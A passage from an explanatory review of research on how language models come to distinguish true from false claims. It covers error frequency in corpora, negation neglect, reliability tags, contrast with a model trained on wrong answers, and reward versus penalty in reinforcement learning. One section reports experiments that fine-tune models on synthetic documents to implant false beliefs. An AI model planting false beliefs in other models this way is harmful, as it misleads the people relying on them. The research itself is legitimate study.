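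−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.50 when 80% of the texts are correct and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when half are. At 99% it is only 0.06, which is still enough to affect training.

A one-layer network can check a statement by cancellation. When it processes "capital of France", it adds the memorised attribute, Paris, to its internal state and subtracts the subject, France. When it processes the attribute given in the text, it subtracts that attribute and adds the subject it belongs to. These terms all cancel if the text gives Paris, but if it gives Rome, four remain: Paris and Italy with a plus sign, and Rome and France with a minus sign. If each term has strength 1, the squared length of their sum is 4 for the wrong capital and 0 for the right one.

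The network then rescales its whole internal state to a fixed length, a standard step called normalisation. After a correct pair, there are few leftovers, so the signal for "British" takes up more of the fixed length and the prediction is confident. The leftovers from a wrong pair take up much of that length, which spreads the prediction more evenly. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that true and false texts separate along a direction in this network only with this rescaling.

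When they trained all parts of such a network on texts that were 99% correct, it learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts. At that stage, it gave the correct second attribute a probability of almost 1 even when the first attribute was wrong. A truth direction appeared quite suddenly after about 7,500 batches, and the network became less confident after false pairs at about the same time. The direction also appeared when 99.9% of the texts were correct, but not when all of them were, so the training texts had to include some falsehoods, though these didn't need to be labelled.

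Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B. The probability the model gave to the right answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the truth direction to its activations raised that probability, even after false sentences. They don't expect large models to use exactly the same mechanism, since large models have many more components and real falsehoods are not uniformly random.

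*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers a related explanation, that a model can group writers with common features into personas, some more truthful than others. For example, it might learn that encyclopedia-style texts are usually accurate, and apply this to a subject on which it has seen few such texts. The four-token experiment shows that a model can also learn to separate true statements from false ones even when they don't differ in style.

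On both accounts, a base model uses its information about truth to imitate writers, including unreliable ones like the careless pupil. In the four-token experiment, "true" only means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. If most texts gave the wrong capital for a country, the same mechanism would treat the right capital as false.

### Correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers

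*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether prediction favours correct answers when they are no more frequent than errors. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. One problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and arrives at 2x + 15. In one corpus the errors were random, so the last step might become 2x + 11. In another the errors were coherent, with one wrong rule producing all the errors for a given type of problem. For brackets, the rule was a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

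Researchers usually test models trained only on text by checking whether they give the correct solution a higher probability than one incorrect solution. This comparison overstates a model's accuracy when errors vary. Suppose that half of the solutions to a type of problem are correct and the other half are spread evenly over ten different errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct answer is more probable than any single error, although the errors also have a total probability of 0.5.

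Krestnikov instead listed every error that the program generating the corpus could have made, about 12 per problem on average, and added up their probabilities. The score is

P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors)

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the errors take. So does a model that memorises the two solutions it has seen for each problem.

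| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one in the corpus | Random errors: pairwise comparisons won | Coherent errors: share against the false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

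At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had 59.0% of the probability against random errors, a much weaker preference than the pairwise result of 87.4% suggests. Small models also give probability to wrong answers they have never seen, so their low scores don't show that they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a similar corpus without errors, the smallest gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability on a comparable list, while the largest gave it 99.7%. On a second corpus, the preference for correct solutions appeared from 12 million parameters upwards and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

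The models showed no preference at any size for correct solutions over solutions that followed the coherent false rule. Their scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter on average, and a shorter text has fewer tokens to predict. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. The result was similar for Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "France" had been changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models preferred the original paragraphs in 46% to 49% of comparisons.

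Frequency also affected the two kinds of error differently. When a coherent false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When the rule produced 80%, they preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. But when each correct solution appeared alongside four different random errors, the correct one still received 36.1% of the probability at 86 million parameters, although it made up only 20% of the solutions in the corpus.

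Scattering errors over many forms makes pairwise comparison misleading, but it can also make the correct answer the most likely single answer, even when most of the probability is on errors. When the 86-million-parameter models always chose the most likely next token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and those trained with a coherent false rule solved 35.5%.

### Compression and predictability

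Krestnikov originally attributed the preference to compression, proposing that training favours short descriptions of the text, as Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner does. A model can store the correct rule once and use it for every problem, but it has to store each random error separately. A coherent false rule takes as little space to store as the correct one, so the model should be equally likely to follow either. If this were the whole explanation, the model should favour the correct rule more strongly when the false rule is more complicated.

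Two experiments didn't confirm this. In the first, the errors came from several false rules chosen at random. Using two rules instead of one raised the proportion of pairwise comparisons won from 47% to 79%, but the correct share against all errors stayed at about 48%. In the second, a single false rule added an amount from a table to a product, and the table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. Larger tables raised the correct share against the error in the corpus from 55.6% to 71.8%, but the share against all possible errors didn't rise with complexity (55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%). Krestnikov withdrew the claim that these experiments had measured an effect of compression.

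Another experiment varied how easily a model could predict which error would appear. The corpus again added one of ten amounts to a product, but the last digit of one number in the problem determined the amount. For example, a last digit of 7 might always mean adding 3, so that 7 × 8 becomes 59. The list of possible errors used for scoring stayed the same. At 474 million parameters, the correct share was 54.9% when the error was random and 43.4% when the digit determined it. The difference was similar in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. When the error depended on two or three digits, which was harder to learn, the share was about 49%.

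This result suggests that predictability has an effect, but it doesn't show that the models preferred the false answers. The correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the error that the corpus would have used. The total fell below 50% because the models also gave probability to other errors on the list, which may mean only that they were less sure of the correct answer. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may have learned the arithmetic to different degrees.

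The table with one entry is an exception to the finding that coherent errors compete equally with correct solutions. It is a single consistent rule, because it always adds the same amount to the first product and leaves the rest of the solution correct. Yet when the two were compared, the correct solution got 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

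These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and the corpora contain simple mathematics, so the percentages may not hold for larger models or other kinds of text. But the pattern fits the four-token experiment, where the false attributes were random and therefore harder to predict than the true ones. If the false attributes had followed a consistent rule and been as common as the true ones, a network could still have learned to tell the two kinds of text apart, but it could not have learned from the prediction loss which kind was true.

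Training a model to predict text favours consistent claims. These are often true, because people who calculate correctly all get the same answer, while those who make careless slips get different ones. Consistency is a less reliable sign of truth for misconceptions, such as the false belief that humans have exactly five senses, which is as consistent as a fact and repeated in many texts.

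## What do examples of wrong answers add?

A person who knows that a common belief is false can mark it as wrong for a model by saying so in the training text, training a second model on wrong answers and comparing the two, or penalising the model for each wrong answer. Saying in the text that a claim is false often fails, although it looks like the simplest method.

### Documents that flag a claim as false

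In May 2026, Mayne and colleagues reported an effect called negation neglect. They fine-tuned models on documents that present a claim and flag it as false. The rate at which the models treated the claim as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, close to the 92.4% they reached when trained on documents without the flags. When the researchers put the flagged documents in the prompt instead, the rate was only 15.3%. The models could take the flags into account when reading the documents, but mostly didn't learn from them in training.

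Belief depended heavily on the wording. It reached 39.9% when the documents included corrections, but was 0% and 7% when the negation was inside the sentence that stated the claim.

The prediction loss may explain why a model can learn a false claim from a document that warns the claim is false. Suppose a document opens with a warning that its contents are false, then says twenty times that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Each repetition raises the probability of "450" after words like "bake the cake at". The model could learn to write 450 only after a warning, but the document doesn't train it to do so, because it doesn't show what an unflagged text on the subject would say. With a sentence such as "Cakes do not bake at 450°F", the model learns to predict the number after "not", so the negation is part of what it learns.

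The cake example comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), who had already found something similar in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model on synthetic articles, textbook passages and other documents, all supporting one false claim. In one version, every document began with a warning that it was written to make language models believe something false. In another, the warning also listed the false parts. The warnings weakened the model's belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Yet the model easily recognised that the documents were false when the researchers asked whether it could trust them.

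An instruction to pretend was better than a warning at keeping the model from treating false claims as true. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations that began by listing the false claims and telling it to act as if they were true. When tested without that instruction, the trained model did not treat the claims as true. They think this training changes how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The instruction was less effective at the top of a document, where it reduced the model's tendency to treat the claims as true but did not eliminate it.

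A false claim in the prompt has much less influence than one in the training data. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model a false fact in its instructions and asked simple questions about it. They counted the model as believing the fact only if it acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it, which happened 9% of the time. When they decoded the model's internal activations, words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared unusually strongly. Models fine-tuned on documents about a particular false fact no longer showed this sign of disbelief in it.

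These results weaken the argument that denials in a corpus can replace labels. That argument assumed a learner that can interpret denials. The fine-tuned models had this ability, since they could apply a warning in their input, but the ability did not reliably affect how training changed their weights.

It is less clear that the same thing happens during pretraining. The fine-tuning documents repeat one claim thousands of times, and no other documents in the set contradict it. A web corpus that includes debunkings of a myth usually also includes texts that simply state the truth. Writers also often put the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "the moon landing was not faked", and the models learned this form well. The experiments therefore show that models can learn a claim as fact even when the text labels it false, but they don't show that models learn most of the myths in their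 pretraining data as facts.

### Tags that mark reliable text

A label may work better if it appears across many subjects and the model can learn what it predicts. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with invented names for famous people. One training text might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, and another might ask what xyz did and answer "Queen". Each definition began with one of two tags, both meaningless strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the second never did.

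The researchers then trained the model on new definitions without any questions. It learned more from those with the reliable tag, although all the training was ordinary next-token prediction. The difference was larger in bigger models and when the tags were more consistent. But the model hadn't learned to ignore the unreliable tag, since false definitions in the first stage still lowered its accuracy slightly compared with having no definitions. When the researchers asked directly who a name referred to, definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

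Slocum and colleagues also found that models believed a false claim equally whether it was attributed to well-known institutions, fictional ones or nobody. This is compatible with the experiment with invented names, where the tag indicated whether a definition would help with the questions, so learning the tag's meaning lowered the loss. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, the source did not help to predict anything else.

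In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, using tags throughout. In one experiment, an automatic classifier scored each sentence for offensive language, and the researchers put a good or bad tag in front of the sentence based on its score. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence. When prompted with the good tag, it produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags. Adding the tags only in a later stage of training was much less effective.

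The tagged corpus differed from the documents with warnings in two important ways. It contained good and bad text side by side, so the model could learn how they differ. The researchers also supplied the good marker when they tested the model, whereas the models trained on flagged claims answered questions that carried no flag. The model still learned the sentences marked as bad, but the markers let the researchers prompt it for good text.

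These tags marked offensive language and, in further experiments, personal data and untidy code. A classifier can detect all of these from the text alone, but it usually can't detect falsehood that way. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that tags giving a detailed quality score let a model reach the same test performance with 60 billion tokens as it otherwise reached with 100 billion, while coarse tags made no noticeable difference. Pretraining can therefore use labels, but somebody would still have to find out which statements in the corpus are true.

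### A second model trained on wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, kept right and wrong answers in separate models. They began with Mistral-7B, a base model, and ARC, a collection of school science questions with several options each. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on questions with their right answers, and another on the same questions with a wrong option chosen at random. Both copies learned by next-token prediction, and neither was penalised for anything. The contrast came in only at the end, when the researchers scored each option by

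log P(option | question, right-answer model) − log P(option | question, wrong-answer model)

and chose the option with the highest score. This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

One of the questions asks which substance is a compound. The right answer is table salt, and salt water is a tempting wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right-answer model gives "salt water" a probability of 0.020 and "table salt" 0.015, so on its own it would choose salt water. If the wrong-answer model gives them 0.040 and 0.010, dividing the first model's probabilities by the second's gives 0.5 for salt water and 1.5 for table salt, and the comparison picks the right answer.

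| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Right answers only | Ratio of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |

Training on all 6,615 right answers raised Mistral's accuracy on ARC by about six percentage points, and each doubling of their number added less than one point on average. Wrong answers had a much more sudden effect. Going from 64 to 128 of them added nearly 15 points with only eight more updates. The right-answer model wasn't necessary, since comparing the wrong-answer model with the untouched base model gave a similar curve.

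Hamdan and Yuret also varied the wrong answers. Wrong options from the same question worked best, but even unrelated text helped. When the second model learned to answer science questions with phrases such as "is playing the piano", the ratio still picked the right answer 70% of the time, more often than the model trained on right answers alone.

### What the likelihood ratio detects

Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the base model already had the knowledge. A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed to answer more than a thousand other questions, so most of what the model uses to tell right options from wrong ones must have come from pretraining. On this reading, the extra training only makes that knowledge easier to use.

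Another possibility is that the ratio corrects for answers that are likely whatever the question is, because they use common words or phrases. Dividing by a second probability removes this advantage. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) did this without training on any wrong answers. It divided the probability of each option by how likely that option was given the general task but not the particular question. This consistently improved the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on multiple-choice tests. A model trained to answer science questions with unrelated text may provide a similar correction, because its answers depend less on the question, and that would account for the 70% result.

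Cancelling plausibility doesn't easily explain the rest. Training the wrong-answer model made wrong options on test questions much more likely and right options less likely, although the model never saw a right answer during fine-tuning. If it had learned only to write plausible answers, right options should have become more likely too, since they are at least as plausible as wrong ones. It must have used some property that distinguishes the two.

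That property might be style rather than truth. People who write test questions may give wrong options a recognisable style, which the second model could have learned to imitate. This is a particular concern for HellaSwag, because people wrote its right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. On ARC, one comparison suggests that style isn't the whole explanation. Wrong options from the same question helped most, although those from other ARC questions have the same style. A stronger check would be to hide the questions and see how well the ratio picks the right options from their wording alone.

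The two readings are therefore compatible. Subtracting what makes an answer plausible leaves a useful score only if the models contain further information about whether the answer is correct. Earlier probing experiments also found a feature in base models that separates true statements from false ones. With the likelihood ratio, a small number of labelled mistakes can make such information affect the choice of answer. But choosing an answer is easier than writing one, because the right answer is already among the options. Hamdan and Yuret note that their pair of models is hard to use for generating text.

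Plausible mistakes may be useful for the same reason in other kinds of training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes a method that trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with convincing reasoning and uses them as negative examples. An obviously wrong answer already has a low probability, so lowering it further helps little.

### Penalties for a model's own mistakes

Zhu and colleagues separated the effect of rewarding right answers from that of penalising wrong ones in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and gave a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. One copy of the model learned only from its right answers, and another only from its wrong ones. The table below gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts. It includes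 GRPO, a standard method that uses both right and wrong answers. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems, and those in AIME are harder.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right and wrong answers (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
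| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

Training with penalties alone worked almost as well as the standard method when the model had a single attempt. Training on right answers alone gave a similar gain in one attempt but lowered the score for 256 attempts on both tests. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are small, since each of the test's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points.

Penalizing a wrong answer can help because lowering its probability raises the others. Suppose a model has learned a common mistake and answers 7 + 5 with 12, 13 or 11 at probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. It samples 13 and receives a reward of −1. The score of 13 then changes by −0.4, that of 12 by +0.3 and that of 11 by +0.1. After this update, the probabilities are about 0.44 for 12, 0.44 for 13 and 0.12 for 11. The answer 12 gained more than 11 because it was already more likely, even though the penalty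 didn't indicate that 12 was correct.

If 11 had been the likelier alternative, it would have gained more than 12. The model would then produce 11 more often and be penalized for that too, so with only three candidates it would eventually settle on 12. But this process is slow when the right answer has a low probability. If 13 has a probability of 0.9, 11 has 0.099 and 12 has 0.001, a penalty for 13 raises the score of 11 by 0.099 and the score of 12 by only 0.001. This is why Zhu and colleagues describe penalties as refining what a model already knows.

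They also trained and tested Qwen3-4B, which can write out long reasoning before it answers, with that reasoning switched off. After training on penalties alone, it solved 94.0% of the MATH problems in one attempt, close to the 94.5% it achieved with the reasoning switched on. Training on right answers alone did not improve it. The model already had the ability before this training, and penalties were enough to make it use that ability without the long reasoning. Whether reward training can also take a model beyond what its base model could do is a separate question.

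### Why rewards and penalties give different results

It is odd that rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones have different effects. The probabilities of giving a right answer and a wrong one add up to 1, so raising the first is the same as lowering the second. If training used every possible answer, weighted by its probability, rewards alone and penalties alone would produce identical updates.

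The checker from the earlier example accepts both "12" and "twelve", which have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. Here, "13" has the remaining 0.4. The table shows how the scores change after each possible sample.

| Sample | Change for "12" | Change for "twelve" | Change for "13" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12", rewarded | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| "twelve", rewarded | −0.4 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| "13", penalised | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
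| Average update from rewards alone | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.24 |
| Average update from penalties alone | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.24 |

Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones produce the same update on average, but individual updates differ. Rewarding "12" makes "twelve" less likely, even though both are right, whereas penalizing "13" makes both more likely. If the model happens to sample "12" a few times in a row, the rewards make "12" more likely, so it is sampled and rewarded even more often. With only eight samples for each problem, such accidents can accumulate, which would explain why training on right answers alone reduced the variety of the model's solutions. Other details of the training also make the two approaches differ. For instance, Zhu and colleagues' method averages over the tokens in an answer, so each token counts for more in a short answer than in a long one.

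Rewarding right answers already lowers the scores of wrong ones, an effect that *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts* (2026) calls a "probability tax". A model trained only on its own right answers still depends on labels, because a checker must first identify and discard the wrong ones. Comparing training on right answers with training on wrong ones therefore shows which samples are more useful, but not whether a model can learn without information about what is correct.

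*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares the parts of the update that come from penalised and rewarded answers. The penalised part was closer in direction to the whole update, at an angle of 28.0° compared with 40.5° for the rewarded part, though the rewarded part was somewhat larger. The paper concludes that correcting errors drives learning more than reinforcing successes does. But the smaller angle could also mean that the penalised samples happened to be less noisy, and it doesn't show which part improves the model's answers.

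### When penalties alone are not enough

Other researchers have found that penalties alone can work, at least for a while. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that already wrote long chains of reasoning. They continued each run until performance levelled off. On four tests unlike the training problems, the smaller model averaged 41.3% before training, 44.1% after learning from right answers only, 46.1% after wrong answers only and 44.9% after both. The larger model averaged 61.3% after right answers only and about 64.7% after either wrong answers only or both. They conclude that right answers mainly help a model fit its training problems, while wrong answers help it with new ones.

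In December 2025, Tang, Zhan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and found that the result depended on the model:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Zhu and colleagues had used, improved with either signal alone but improved more with both.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from another model's written reasoning, got worse with either signal alone. It improved steadily only with both.
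- Qwen3-8B-Base, a general base model, made no steady progress with penalties alone and eventually produced garbled text. With rewards alone, its score first fell sharply and then recovered as it learned to guess answers without working through the problem.

Tang and colleagues conclude that penalties alone help only certain models and that training needs both signals. They attribute the garbled text to how a penalty redistributes probability. In the example with three answers, any probability that 13 lost had to go to 12 or 11. A real model chooses each token from many thousands, nearly all of which make no sense in context. If training keeps penalising the likely tokens and never reinforces a right answer, some of their probability goes to irrelevant ones.

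The choice of model does not easily explain the conflict with Mu and colleagues, because their larger model was also DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They found that penalties alone left its score on one set of competition problems almost unchanged and raised its average on the unfamiliar tests. The two groups used different training problems and versions of the algorithm, and the length of training may also matter. Tang and colleagues saw the damage increase as training continued, and Zhu and colleagues report that their model declined noticeably after several hundred updates with penalties alone. Adding a small reward for right answers prevented that decline.

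Rewards alone have also failed in smaller models. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters collapsed within 20 updates when it learned only from its better answers. On the number puzzle Countdown, models trained this way gave answers without any reasoning, much as Qwen3-8B-Base did. A model with 1.5 billion parameters also collapsed when it learned from raw rewards that weren't first compared with the rewards for other answers. This supports the idea that much of the difference between the signals comes from noise in small samples.

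Training seems to work best when it gives more weight to wrong answers than to correct ones but still uses both. Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results by giving rewards a tenth of the weight of penalties. Tang and colleagues tested the same method on three models, and on each one it scored 2.0 to 2.8 points higher than GRPO, averaged over five sets of problems. In their own experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving rewards half the weight of penalties worked best.

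## Does reward for correct answers create abilities or select existing ones?

Penalties for wrong answers can make a model use abilities it already has, but researchers disagree about whether reward training can also create new ones. To test this, they give a model many attempts at each problem before and after the training.

### Success in many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Hence

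pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 256. A test with a single attempt would nearly always count this problem as a failure.

When researchers average pass@k over a set of problems, which of two models scores higher can depend on k. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of its attempts and another on 2%, and reward training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only the first.

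Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and then overtook them on every test. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Six reward algorithms gave similar results.

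Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base models predicted the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already produce them. In their view, reward training selects good solutions from the range the base model can produce, and often narrows that range. How much it narrows depends on the training signal, since Zhu and colleagues trained with penalties alone and the success rate at 256 attempts did not fall.

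Training on solutions written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Those solutions can contain methods that the weaker model would never try, whereas reward training uses only the model's own attempts. This evidence suggests that positive examples from outside can teach a model abilities that it does not gain from contrasting its own right and wrong answers.

### Lucky guesses and short training

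With enough attempts, a model can reach the right final answer by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the base model had produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had done so for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base model relied more on luck. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess would almost never pass all the tests.

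It is harder to rule out that the training was too short. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence on both sides. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reward training. Given 64 sampled attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. However, a single sampled answer was already right 23.5% of the time on average, so these problems were never far beyond the base model's ability.

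In a second model, most of the early improvement came from formatting. Du and colleagues gave answers a strict score, which required a particular marker around the final number, and a lenient score, which ignored the format. A short run of reward training raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%. The researchers got about the same result without reward training by strengthening a few of the starting model's internal features. Most of these features responded to things like arithmetic operators, line breaks and the start of a new step.

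The run had levelled off because its settings kept shrinking the updates, not because the model had reached a limit. When the researchers continued for 2,000 steps with updates of constant size, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The margins of error they give for similar scores span about 16 points, so the size of this gain is uncertain. The test with 64 attempts used a different model, so it doesn't show whether this model could already have achieved the later gains with more attempts.

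Worked examples in the prompt can produce much of the improvement that reward training does. In the same study, adding examples raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reward training without examples. But on MATH, a harder benchmark, examples raised the score from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while reward training raised it to 61.4%. Selection therefore seems to explain nearly all of the gain on easy problems, but it is less clear whether it explains the gain on harder ones.

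### What counts as within reach

A language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so a base model with unlimited attempts would eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that their base models succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. The dispute is partly about how improbable a solution must be for the base model before producing it reliably after training counts as a new ability.

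In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a problem as beyond a model if the model succeeds less than about 2.3% of the time, which is roughly the highest success rate compatible with failing 128 times in a row. They treat it as within the model's abilities if at least one attempt in eight succeeds. They argue that reward training can move a problem from the first group to the second just by making each step more reliable.

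If a solution takes n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability s, and any mistake ruins the answer, then the whole solution succeeds with probability sⁿ. For five steps, raising s from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the success rate from 0.24% to about 17%.

The effect is much larger for longer problems. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and reward training raises the reliability of each step from 50% to 90%. The success rate then rises from 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, to 0.9²⁰, about 12%. The base model would need about 136,000 attempts to match the trained model's chance of success in one. For a problem with 40 steps, it would need about 16 billion. In a comparison at 1,024 attempts, the 20-step problem would look newly solvable, even though the base model could already do each step half the time.

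To test this, Wang and colleagues used reward to train models only on problems with a single operation, in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, including one based on the turns of a Rubik's cube. They then tested the models on problems with two to five operations. The models solved problems they had failed before. Their success on longer problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96. Some skills got worse, because training that raises the average reward can lower performance on particular problems.

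The formula is a simplification, since a model may correct an earlier mistake. But it explains how reward can make whole problems solvable for the first time by only strengthening existing skills at single steps.

### Teaching models to combine skills

Making each step more reliable helps only if the model can combine the steps. To test whether reward teaches a model to do this, several groups controlled which skills the model learned first and which combinations it saw.

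In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used next-token training to teach a model individual functions that transform strings of letters. For example, one function might reverse a string and another might repeat its last letter, so applying both in turn to "abc" gives "cbaa". They then rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that combined the functions. The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen, including ones with more functions than any in its reward training. It could also combine skills in a different task after learning only the separate skills for that task. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

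Yuan and colleagues found that a model rewarded for single functions became very good at them but still failed to combine them. They also argue that the evidence from pass@k applies only to tests on which the base model already does well when given many attempts, where reward can add little.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could combine facts from memory with facts in its prompt. The researchers invented biographies and taught a small model to answer questions from each source separately. A combined question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a publication's new chief editor. The prompt would name the editor, and the model would have to recall the rest. The researchers rewarded correct answers to combined questions, but left some sequences of relations out of the training questions, and some relations out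 entirely.

Reward nearly doubled the model's accuracy, even on questions with withheld relations. Even with 512 attempts, the model before reward did not match the model after it. Reward also moved the first mistake from typically 19% of the way through the chain of facts to 72%. That mistake usually came when the model had to use the prompt before reward, and when it had to recall a fact afterwards.

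Models that had learned only one of the two separate skills did not generalise well after reward training. Models that had learned from worked examples of combined questions gained little from reward training, and their earlier versions matched them when given up to 32 attempts. With enough of these examples, next-token training reached 90% accuracy on familiar sequences of relations but only 18% when a relation was new.

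In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They rewarded models on puzzles with three or four numbers, but withheld the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions, such as A/B + C + D. A model learned to use these patterns anyway. The base model could already write such expressions, but it very rarely wrote one that solved the puzzle it was given, even when the researchers drew 512 times as many samples as in training.

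In another experiment, the models also learned to solve puzzles longer than those in their training. Within 32 attempts, the smallest model solved 68% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% of those with six, after training on puzzles with at most four. Park and colleagues treat this as a separate achievement, because a model can repeat a familiar procedure more times without being able to form a new combination at the same length.

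Some combinations remained hard. The numbers 6, 1, 3 and 4 make 24 as 6/(1 − 3/4). A model writing this from left to right must commit to dividing 6 before it has written the divisor. The smallest model's answers were right 61% of the time when it divided one number by an expression made of the other three, compared with 88% when it divided one pair of numbers by another.

### When reward failed to teach combination

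Other experiments found much less evidence that reward creates abilities. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for solving problems that needed one of two mathematical skills, and withheld problems that needed both from training. The model improved strongly on each skill but only slightly on problems that needed both.

One example from Sun and colleagues pairs finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers with finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. A model can combine string functions by applying one and then the other, but here it must extend the idea of a common divisor from whole numbers to polynomials. Sun and colleagues designed their combinations to require this sort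 of integration. They also tested problems where the practised method fails and the model needs a different one, and accuracy on most of these stayed near zero.

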